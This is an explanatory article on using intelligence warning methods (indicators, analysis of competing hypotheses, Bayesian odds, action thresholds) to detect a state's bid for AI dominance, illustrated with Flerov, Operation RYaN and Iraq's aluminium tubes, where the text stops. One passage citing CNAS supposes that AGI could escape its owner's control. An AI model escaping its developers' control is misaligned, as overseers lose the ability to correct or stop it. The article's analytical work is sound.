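# Warning Signs of a Bid for AI Dominance, and How to Tell Them from Ordinary AI Progress

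## What is a bid for AI dominance, and what does warning intelligence do?

Indications and warning is the intelligence practice of listing in advance the steps a hostile state would probably take before it acts, then watching for those steps to judge whether a threat is developing. American agencies developed the practice after the Second World War, with Pearl Harbor in mind, and for four decades they mainly used it to watch for a surprise move by the Soviet Union or its allies. Some strategists now fear that a government could surprise its rivals by using advanced artificial intelligence to gain a power advantage they can never undo. Methods for spotting an army on the move may not work for detecting such an attempt.

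Suppose the leading AI laboratory in a rival country used to sell each new model within weeks of finishing it, but since last spring has offered the public only older ones. It is still hiring, and its electricity use is still climbing. An analyst in another capital might suspect the start of a secret national project, but the same facts would fit a company that can't afford to serve an expensive model to millions of people, one that fears theft, or one whose safety tests went badly. An analyst in Beijing watching a laboratory in San Francisco would face the same problem as one in Washington watching a laboratory in Hangzhou.

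Training is building a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on huge quantities of data and practice tasks. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or do a task. Compute is the computing power used for training and running models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including for AI research, whether or not the public can use it too. Frontier laboratories are the organisations that build the most capable models of their time. In these terms, the analyst has seen a frontier laboratory end public release but has seen nothing of its internal deployment, which is the part that might matter.

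### Indicators, indications and judgement

Cynthia Grabo was an intelligence analyst for the US government from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in strategic warning from 1949. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified textbook based on what she had learned. The condensed public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), is still a very good guide to how strategic warning is done.

An indicator, as Grabo uses the word, is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and analysts list it before anything has happened. An indication is information that somebody is taking the step. For example, "stops releasing its best models" is an indicator, and a report that a particular laboratory stopped in March is an indication. Official usage is looser. The US Joint Staff's manual on intelligence, *JP 2-0* (2013), defines an indicator as "an item of information", which is nearer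 to Grabo's indication, and the same edition removed the phrase "indications and warning" from the military dictionary. Grabo's distinction is worth keeping because analysts who have to write the list first will find it a little harder to decide afterwards that whatever the rival did was sinister.

US agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948, reasoning that any country preparing for war must do certain things, and that analysts could work these out beforehand and describe them in detail. Instead of "mobilization of manpower", a list might include a dozen separate steps. Grabo names three kinds of knowledge that go into a list: logic and long precedent (every army needs supplies and an order to attack), the particular state's military doctrine, and that state's behaviour in a recent crisis. She valued real behaviour far above theory, and the Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia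 in 1968 led to several refinements in the American lists. An analyst who wants a list for AI dominance can draw on plenty of logic and some published policy. But there is no known case of a state making such a bid with advanced AI, so the analyst has no real behaviour to learn from or check the list against.

Grabo warns that a major crisis will involve only a small fraction of the steps on a comprehensive list of indicators, and that collectors will observe a smaller fraction still. Indicators are also an unreliable guide to timing. Agencies once sorted them into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Agencies also dropped some preparations that were too slow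 to bear on any particular decision. Grabo gives a programme to build large numbers of submarines as a doubtful case. By that standard, the steady growth of a country's data centres would hardly belong on a list.

She insists most strongly that "mere ticking off of items" has never produced a warning and never will. She compares the analyst's position to a trial. A prosecutor with a great deal of evidence can still lose because the key witness is unreliable or the defendant had no evident motive, while in another case a few facts persuade everyone. A warning is a conclusion that someone draws from the facts, and in her words it can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". One simple reason counting fails for AI is that a single decision can produce several signs. A laboratory that decides to protect itself against spies may tighten its security, publish less research and release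 fewer models, and an analyst with a checklist would count these as three separate signs.

Grabo asks analysts to be suspicious in a disciplined way. They should hold on to an odd piece of information until they know it is wrong or have a really satisfactory "other explanation" for it, and not settle for the most comforting one. They should also remember that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an analyst with no current information could report "nothing unusual" and usually be right. The Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the directive that governs US military warning, likewise calls for "full evaluation of alternative hypotheses".

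One of Grabo's rules applies poorly to AI. She held that an extraordinary build-up of military force is often the best single indication of intent, because states do not ordinarily pay for great concentrations of combat power without expecting to use them. Armoured divisions massed on a border have few uses besides fighting, whereas computing power has many uses, most of which earn money. An analyst who saw a rival assemble an enormous stock of AI chips could safely conclude that the rival meant to use them, but not for what purpose.

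An analyst's judgement becomes a warning only once it is communicated. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that American agencies had never settled on one definition of warning, but that three requirements kept recurring: somebody must communicate the warning, in time, and persuasively enough to reduce surprise and enable a decision. John Bird, once the senior US intelligence officer for warning, told an interviewer that "warning that comes too late is not warning". Warnings that come too early also do harm, because officials stop listening. Strategic warning, which recent writers measure in months or years, is the relevant kind for the building of a national AI project. Tactical warning covers days or weeks.

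### What would count as a bid

The phrase "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. For the purpose of warning, a dominance bid is a state's deliberate attempt to use advanced AI to gain a lasting power advantage that it expects rivals will be unable to resist or reverse.

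In a bid for AI dominance, a government must be seeking power over other states. A company seeking customers does not qualify, however big it is, unless the state takes over its work or steers it toward that aim. The advantage sought must also be broad enough that rivals could not counter it on the matters they care about most. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries widely but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that fear and could decide their fate. Attempting a strategic monopoly is plainly a bid, and attempting subnuclear dominance is one if the state thinks rivals could never catch up. The test of permanence is what the leaders expect, because a government can make a serious bid and be wrong about what it would win.

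Much aggressive behaviour falls short of a bid for dominance. A government may want its firms to sell most of the world's AI services, or it may want to stay a year ahead, knowing that it must work each year to keep a lead that a rival can still hope to overtake. Political language often blurs these aims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is too vague to show which aim he has in mind. They also quote a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. This case is harder to judge. The recommendation named a capability and not a plan for subduing anyone, yet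 Hendrycks and colleagues, all working in the United States, interpreted the proposed project as an attempt at strategic monopoly. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably do the same. Rendall and colleagues judge that China, for its part, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The definition depends on what leaders want and expect, which satellites cannot show. Judging this correctly would matter much more if governments adopted the policy that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As in nuclear deterrence, each state would hold back from a dominance bid because it expected rivals to sabotage the project before it could finish. Rivals could escalate from spying on a laboratory's messages to having insiders or hackers covertly spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power,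 missile strikes on the building, and finally wider conflict. The paper presents this as the situation that great powers are already in, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's work for deterrence to hold.

MAIM depends on states being able to tell a destabilising project from an acceptable one. Like any threat, it deters a state only if holding back keeps that state safe. If rivals are likely to wreck its data centres whether or not it makes a bid, the threat gives it no reason to abstain. According to the paper, states resort to sabotage when they believe a rival's project poses an unacceptable risk, and that belief can be mistaken. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a facility running a customer-service chatbot, while a missed bid would mean that the deterrent never operated. Hendrycks and colleagues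 propose inspections and mutual observation so that states do not disable data centres that merely run consumer services. They also count defining thresholds for escalation among their "wicked problems", which have no purely technical fix.

Even inside the laboratory, the line between a bid for dominance and ordinary AI progress is blurry. The paper's main route to a strategic monopoly is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. A firm can begin this process simply because it wants to finish its next product sooner.

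### Five other explanations

The laboratory in the opening example may have stopped releasing its best models for a reason other than joining a dominance bid. An analyst would have to rule out the same five rival explanations for this indicator and for any other.

- Commercial competition. The new model may cost more to run than customers will pay, or the firm may profit more by keeping it for its own engineers. Private companies lead the field, and CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from a Washington think tank, expects their incentives to do much to determine how AI capabilities spread.
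- Protection against theft. Every outside connection is a possible way in for a foreign service, so the laboratory may restrict the model to a few machines and a few people. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
- Safety or misuse concerns. Tests may have shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the laboratory may be holding it back until it has safeguards that work.
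- Catching up or hedging against a rival. The government may believe that the other side is ahead and want the model for its own defences. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Such a programme would be secretive and hostile in its methods, and its purpose would be to avoid coming under someone else's dominance.
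- Domestic political control. Officials may fear what their own citizens would do with the model, such as organise against the government or get round its censors.

These explanations are not exclusive. A company can worry about both theft and costs, and a government making a bid could give any of the five as its public reason. Hedging causes the most trouble, because a state that fears a rival's bid will take many of the same steps as a bidder, and the rival will be watching. Useful indicators are diagnostic, meaning they are much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Analysts can express this difference as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if there is a bid divided by its probability if there is none.

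### Would an AI lead bring dominance?

Scholars disagree about whether AI could give a country dominance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever drones the attacker has. The attacker would need to destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons at once, in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could respond to this threat by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks or choosing its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Factories would also still have to build any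 brilliant new weapons, and military bureaucracies would have to adopt them.

This argument is persuasive about invasion but less complete about power in general. Fearon concedes he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear strategy might then be among the lesser worries. A state might also lose much of its independence without being invaded.

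The CNAS report on superpowers also covers those wider routes and gives reasons to doubt that AGI would automatically make a state dominant. A state that built AGI would have to turn it into wealth, influence or military strength at a reasonable cost, and sometimes it might fail. AGI could raise economic growth, give its owner more control over the world's information and produce new weapons. It could also escape its owner's control or disrupt politics at home, in which case being ahead might weaken the leading state.

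*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in AI would last. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Better AI makes wider use worthwhile, wider use yields lessons that improve the AI, and the income buys more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations under different assumptions. In some, imitation and the slow adjustment of capital eroded the lead. In others, the feedback passed a threshold, and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance that the follower could not contest through policy changes or market competition alone. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners keep control of it, so the results are better evidence that lasting dominance is possible than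 of how likely it is.

Some of the simulated leaders reached dominance through sales, experience and reinvestment, without runaway improvement in their AI. A country could therefore come to dominate without anyone in its government planning it. This complicates warning, because rivals would have every reason to be concerned but could look carefully for signs of a bid and find none.

Warning is still necessary even if Fearon's doubts are right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. That expectation can cause a race even if it is false. Mueller similarly argues, in a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders who believe a rival is close to a disarming first strike may attack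 to prevent it, even if the strike was never feasible. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower's countermeasures did far more good while the gap was still small, so a government that believed the model would want to act early, when it had the fewest indications.

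## How much can one warning sign tell an analyst?

A government has few early warning signs to go on, so it needs to know how strong each one is as evidence. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause a fever. CIA analyst Richards Heuer used this comparison in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to explain what makes evidence diagnostic. Tighter security at an AI laboratory is a little like a high temperature. It shows that somebody is worried, but they could be worried about thieves, terrorists or their own government.

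### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the explanation they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop looking if it does. This easily misleads them, because most of the evidence fits other explanations too. In a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), he set out a method of the same name for comparing all the explanations at once.

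The analyst starts by listing every reasonable explanation across the top of a table, preferably with help from colleagues who see things differently. The evidence goes down the side, including the analyst's own assumptions about the rival and anything that should have happened by now but hasn't. The analyst then works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each explanation, and removes items that don't help distinguish between them. After that, the analyst reads down the columns, trying to reject explanations rather than prove them. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. The conclusion usually depends on a few items, so the analyst considers whether any of those could be wrong or planted. In the final report, the analyst states how likely each explanation is and which future observations would change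 the conclusion.

A table for a suspected dominance bid would need a column for the bid and one for each of the five rival explanations. Much of what an outsider could see would fit all six explanations, so an analyst might fill forty rows and then delete most of them. Heuer found that people who follow the procedure often realise their judgement depends on very few facts. He also warned them against treating the table's result as the decision.

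The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for analysts working with incomplete and ambiguous information, describes ACH and a related method for indicators. Analysts list the events they would expect under each hypothesis, review the lists regularly, and favour the hypothesis with the most signs observed. The method is useful only to the extent that the lists differ, since an event on all six lists cannot favour any hypothesis. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, used a stricter definition, in which an indicator of X is a set of events whose joint occurrence "would be very unlikely without the occurrence of X". But an analyst also needs to know how likely the events are if X does occur, because an event that is equally unlikely with or without a bid doesn't help to show whether one is happening.

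### What a sign does to the odds

Bayes' rule combines both of those probabilities with what the analyst believed beforehand. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the line below, the upright bar means "given":

P(bid | sign) / P(no bid | sign) = [P(bid) / P(no bid)] × [P(sign | bid) / P(sign | no bid)]

The odds of a bid after seeing the sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is because, before looking, the analyst gives some probability to "there is a bid and the sign appears" and some to "there is no bid and the sign appears". Once the sign has appeared, only those two possibilities are left, so the new odds are the first probability divided by the second.

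Suppose 1,000 national AI projects look alike from outside, and 50 of them, or 5%, are dominance bids. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A common sign appears in 90% of the bids and 60% of the other projects, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It will therefore turn up in 45 of the 50 bids and 570 of the other 950 projects, so 45 of the 615 projects with the sign are bids, or about 7%. An analyst who sees the sign learns very little, since it raises the chance that a project is a bid only from 5% to about 7%.

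A rare sign that appears in 50% of bids and 2% of other projects is far more useful, although it misses half of all bids. Among 1,000 projects, 50 of them bids, it appears in 25 bids and 19 other projects, so seeing it raises the chance of a bid from 5% to about 57%. Someone who forgot the base rate might conclude that a bid is about 96% certain because the sign is 25 times more likely to appear in a bid than in another project. That would be correct only if bids were as common as other projects.

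The common sign is more useful when it is missing. Only 5 of the bids lack it, compared with 380 of the other projects, so its absence lowers the chance of a bid from 5% to about 1.3%. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by one and a half, whereas finding it absent divides them by four. An analyst who deleted the common sign from an ACH table because it fitted every explanation would lose the benefit of noticing later that it wasn't there. (The absence of the rare sign is weaker evidence, and lowers the chance to about 2.6%.)

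Heuer likewise wanted analysts to notice missing evidence, citing the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark. But he thought they should first ask whether they could realistically expect to see the evidence if the hypothesis were true. He believed the United States had neglected this question before India's nuclear tests in 1998. If bidders hid the common sign one time in three, for example, outsiders would see it in 60% of bids, exactly as often as in other projects, so neither its presence nor its absence would help an analyst tell the two apart.

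### Five signs with one cause

Suppose the analyst sees five common signs, each with a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios gives about 7.6, which raises the chance of a bid from 5% to about 29%. The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent among projects that are bids and also among projects that aren't. Within each group, the presence of one sign must not make the others more likely.

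A single government order to protect a laboratory could violate this condition if the laboratory responded by vetting its staff, publishing less, guarding its buildings, cutting its outside connections and delaying its releases. Suppose governments give such an order in 90% of bids and 60% of other cases, and the order always produces all five changes. The five changes are then evidence of only one event, so the ratio is still 1.5 and the chance of a bid is still about 7%.

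Most real cases would fall between these two. The analyst must then estimate the ratio for the second sign given that the first has appeared. If the second sign follows the first in 95% of bids and 90% of other projects, its ratio is only about 1.06, and it raises the chance of a bid from 7.3% to 7.7%. Further reports of the same sign can still help when each one is unreliable. Five of them make it much more certain that the government gave the order, but even complete certainty about the order would leave the chance of a bid at about 7%.

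Double counting can also reassure people too much. If five common signs are all missing and the analyst treats them as independent, the estimated chance of a bid falls to about 1 in 19,500. If one order would have caused all five, the correct figure is still 1.3%, or about 1 in 77.

People find it difficult to account for correlated evidence even when they follow a method. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested both ACH and a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule, and neither helped. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that the ACH users in that experiment tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An ACH table gives every item its own row, which might encourage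 the mistake. Analysts could try to avoid it by asking, before they calculate anything, which of their signs a single decision could have produced.

### The threshold for acting

A probability is useful to a government only if it knows how high the figure must be before it should do something. Let p be the probability of a bid, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed bid, each measured against what would have happened if the government had chosen correctly. By acting, the government risks an average loss of (1 − p) × F. By waiting, it risks p × M. Acting is the better choice when the second loss is bigger than the first, and rearranging the terms gives:

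act if p > F / (F + M)

If a missed bid would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for action is 1 divided by 5, or 20%. The analyst who treated the five signs as independent puts the probability of a bid at 29% and recommends action. A more careful colleague, who traced all five to one order, stays at 7% and recommends waiting, although the two have the same facts and agree about the harms. If the action were sabotage under MAIM, the first analyst would be recommending an attack on a project that had about a 93% chance of not being a bid.

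Each response has its own threshold. Buying more satellite pictures costs little if there is nothing to find, so a 7% chance may be enough to justify it. A missile strike on a data centre could start a war, and if a mistaken strike would be worse than a missed bid, the threshold is above 50%. The formula also assumes that the response works. If sabotage would stop only half of all real bids, the government would gain half as much from it, and the threshold in the example would rise from 20% to 33%.

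If a missed bid is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 5%, the same as the base rate in the example. If it is any worse than that, the government should act before it has seen a single sign, and looking for warnings becomes pointless. People who think a successful bid would mean permanent domination can easily arrive at such a ratio. They should also consider how bad a false alarm could be, because a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could do permanent harm too.

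### Guessing the numbers

The 90% and 50% in the example can only be guesses because there are no known bids to count, whereas a hospital can count how many people with a particular disease have a fever. According to *Limits of Prediction*, a CIA article, analysts do quite well when they use sound methods to extrapolate from the present, but forecasting a break from the norm is a different kind of task. A first bid for AI dominance would be a very sharp break from the norm.

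Analysts have more evidence for estimating how often a sign appears without a bid. They can count how often each sign appears at laboratories that almost certainly have no part in one, although a secret bid or two among them would skew the count slightly. They would have to keep counting, because the 60% in the example is an average over all the innocent explanations, and those can become more or less common. Suppose theft is a concern at half of the projects that aren't bids, and that 95% of those show the common sign, compared with 25% of the rest. The average is 60%. After a well-publicised theft, it might be a concern at 90% of the projects that aren't bids, and the average would rise to 88%. Even if bidders behaved just as before, the likelihood ratio would drop from 1.5 to about 1.02, and the sign would be almost useless.

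People also disagree about the starting probability of a bid. One analyst might think that governments rarely gamble on unproven technology and put it at 1%. Another might take the rival's boasts literally and put it at 20%. Even with the same likelihood ratios, they would reach very different conclusions.

| Chance of a bid beforehand | Common sign seen | Common sign missing | Rare sign seen | Five common signs, wrongly treated as independent |
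|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 20% | 7% |
| 5% | 7% | 1.3% | 57% | 29% |
| 20% | 27% | 6% | 86% | 65% |

If the threshold for action is 20%, the more sceptical analyst would need to see the rare sign, and even that would raise the estimate only just above 20%. The more suspicious analyst is already at 20%, so a single common sign would be enough, though both have done the arithmetic correctly. Analysts in Washington and Beijing would probably each start with a higher estimate for the other's government than that government would think fair, so a weak sign could alarm one side while the other honestly thought it trivial.

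Confirming one of the other explanations for a sign does not rule out a bid, since both can be true. Suppose the analyst learns that foreign spies broke into the laboratory last year. The laboratory would then have tightened its security whether or not there was a bid, so the ratio for that sign falls to about 1. The chance of a bid goes back to 5% rather than to zero, because the break-in gives the analyst no new reason to think that the rival isn't making a bid.

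This is easy to overlook in an ACH table, which gives each explanation its own column. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a paper proposing a more formal method, criticises ACH for giving analysts no help in judging how the explanations interact or when the evidence is strong enough to commit to one. For warning about AI, analysts would be safer comparing "bid" with "no bid" first, and using the rival explanations to estimate how often each sign appears without a bid.

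### Does a structured method make analysts more accurate?

Because so many guesses are involved, an analyst could reasonably choose not to use numbers. Once an invented 5% appears in a briefing, officials may take it for a measurement. ACH does not require numbers, though Heuer allowed analysts to put probabilities in the cells. He thought a completed table would help colleagues who disagreed find the exact point in dispute. Gustafson, in *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military*, argues that structured techniques force analysts to state their reasoning and examine other explanations. An analyst could get all these benefits without using numbers.

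However, leaving out the numbers makes an estimate ambiguous. Heuer pointed out that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance. In the worked example, an analyst might call a bid "unlikely" at either 7% or 29%, and a government with a 20% threshold would need to know which. Invented numbers are therefore worth writing down, as long as everybody remembers that they are invented and tries several different ones.

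The experimental evidence for ACH is weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a comparison by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who reported in 2000 that the method had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that such techniques had still received little systematic evaluation.

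The most relevant test of accuracy is in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. The correct choice had a 46% probability under Bayes' rule. Of the analysts using ACH, 36% chose it, compared with 33% of the others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

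ACH did make the analysts pay more attention to how diagnostic the traits were. Twenty of the 25 who used it took some account of this, compared with eight of the 25 who did not. But only three analysts in the ACH group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 in the other group, probably because ACH has no step for base rates. That omission would be serious in AI warning if bids for dominance are rare.

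An experiment with 50 people could have missed a modest benefit. Only five of the analysts with ACH training followed its rule of relying solely on the evidence against each explanation, so the result reflects how analysts use the method in practice. Dhami and colleagues also argue that if ACH doesn't help with a well-defined puzzle, it is unlikely to help with ambiguous and misleading evidence. That is plausible, but the analysts were given all four possible answers, so the experiment could not test whether ACH helps them think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is part of its purpose.

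Karvetski and Mandel used more lifelike evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not intelligence analysts, to judge in six cases whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The clues used vague words such as "likely", and some came from informants with different reliability ratings. There were no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgements were coherent, for example whether the chances they gave to the two possibilities added up to 100%. People who used ACH made no more coherent judgements than those who didn't.

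Karvetski and colleagues found that telling analysts to apply Bayes' rule one step at a time did not improve their accuracy, and neither did ACH. Teaching may work better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts a brief lesson in organising this kind of problem, using branching diagrams of counted cases much like the 1,000 imaginary projects above. Immediately afterwards, their judgements were more coherent and closer to Bayes' rule. The share of analysts who, in all eight problems, chose the option they had rated likelier rose from 53% to 83%. It is unclear whether the improvement would last for months.

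Karvetski and colleagues got their large gains in accuracy by adjusting each person's probabilities, after people had given them, so that they added up properly, and then combining several people's answers. A warning office could do this with little effort by asking analysts for separate estimates before they discussed a case. Combining the estimates would not help, though, if every analyst had counted the same government order five times.

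## How have warning signs helped or misled in past cases?

There are no past bids for AI dominance to study, so the nearest evidence comes from governments' searches for other secret programmes and planned attacks. Declassified papers now describe many of these searches. This section covers five cases. In the first, a physicist correctly inferred that foreign governments were working on a bomb. In another, Western intelligence badly underestimated a secret weapons programme. The other three were false alarms.

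### The missing physics papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split (undergo fission) without anything hitting them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next year and Flerov joined the armed forces, but he kept reading scientific journals when he could. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war, had disappeared. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, says the gap lasted two years and covered Britain, the United States and Germany.

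Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. He wrote to senior scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin, urging them to restart Soviet nuclear research. In one letter he warned that the first state to make a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world.

Flerov was right that the Americans were building a bomb, but only partly right about why the papers had stopped. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traces the silence to physicists' fear of Nazi Germany. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, began asking colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay a paper. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris kept publishing, partly because they could not believe that everyone else would keep quiet. The physicists'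 self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940, still well before the United States decided to build a bomb. If Flerov had concluded in the autumn of 1940 that the Americans were building one, he would have been premature.

The obvious rival explanation, that foreign physicists were too busy to study uranium, did not fit the timing. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, but American papers on fission stopped appearing more than a year before the United States entered the war, when fission was the most exciting subject in physics. No American had responded to Flerov's own discovery either. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 was a good reason not to reply. That might explain why Americans ignored a Soviet paper, but not why they stopped publishing their own. Flerov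 was justified in rejecting the innocent explanations, although he could not tell from the silence alone whether the physicists were building a bomb or trying to stop Hitler from getting one.

His letter may not have made much difference. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start the British bomb project, discussed the episode in The New York Review of Books (1995) while reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had already obtained the "Maud" report, in which a British scientific committee said that a bomb was feasible, and they had information about a German project. Stalin decided to go ahead, but the programme remained small until after Hiroshima. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, worried that the British papers might be a deception.

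### Operation RYaN

At a secret meeting in May 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov told senior Soviet officials that the Reagan administration was preparing for a possible nuclear first strike. He announced a programme to look for evidence of the preparations he had already said were under way. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and according to the Nuclear Museum it relied mainly on Soviet officers stationed abroad. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* reports that the KGB assigned hundreds of officers to the work and created a special division for it.

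By 1984 they had a catalogue of 292 indicators, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). Some were sensible. Any government about to launch a nuclear war might take warheads out of storage, or send two or three missile submarines to sea from their base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Others were more surprising:

- a large number of official cars parked at the White House
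- officials working in the evenings and on Sundays
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- a mass campaign for blood donations
- the closure of the largest museums
- the mass slaughter of livestock, with the meat put into long-term storage

These ideas made some sense, because a government expecting retaliation would need blood and food, and might want to save its paintings. But officials in Washington also work late during a budget crisis, and bad news from anywhere in the world could lead them to stay at the office, cancel speeches and miss a dinner party, all in one evening. An officer working through the catalogue would then record the full car park and the cancelled plans as separate signs, although they had the same cause.

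Some of the indicators were likely to appear because the KGB was looking for them. The list includes closer surveillance of Soviet citizens, expulsions of Soviet staff and new travel restrictions. Western security services would probably respond in these ways if they noticed hundreds of Soviet officers watching government buildings.

The catalogue also treats innocent explanations as part of the threat. Museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and NATO might keep troops at a high state of readiness under the pretext of an exercise. Museums do close for repairs and armies do hold exercises, but an officer who had learned to see these explanations as pretexts would find it hard to use them to rule out an attack.

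The way officers reported to headquarters made the problem worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because headquarters expected them to. Headquarters then took their reports as confirmation and asked for more. Officers could do their job by sending in harmless details, and presumably looked lazy if they kept saying that nothing was happening.

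The Americans were building up their forces and practising for nuclear war largely because they feared the Soviet Union, not because NATO was preparing a first strike. The KGB did not take this explanation seriously enough. Soviet leaders remembered Hitler's surprise attack in 1941, and missing a real attack seemed far more dangerous to them than believing a false alarm.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its officers in Western Europe an urgent message that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Moscow offered several possible explanations for the alert, including the recent bombing of an American barracks in Beirut and the countdown to a surprise attack. Historians still argue about how dangerous the false alarm became.

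The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, presents Soviet documents in a posting carried by the History News Network. The documents support Gordievsky's description of RYaN and show that concern about the risk of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that there was no nuclear crisis, and that RYaN could hardly have reported an attack because it was not yet operational during Able Archer.

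East German files support part of this. In August 1984, the KGB's catalogue was circulating as a basis for East Germany's own list. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records consultations about the programme that month, so the system was apparently still under construction nine months after the exercise. There could still have been a scare, since officers were already reporting signs in 1983 and an unfinished warning system can produce alarming messages. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were worried, but much less that Able Archer nearly led them to attack. They could have feared war in general without believing that this exercise was the start of one.

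RYaN continued for years after the scare. According to the Wilson Center, the surviving summaries of the KGB's monthly reports run up to April 1989, when Soviet relations with the United States were far better.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and foreign authorities seized a shipment. Iraq wanted more than 100,000 of them (Albright 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*). The CIA thought the tubes were probably for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

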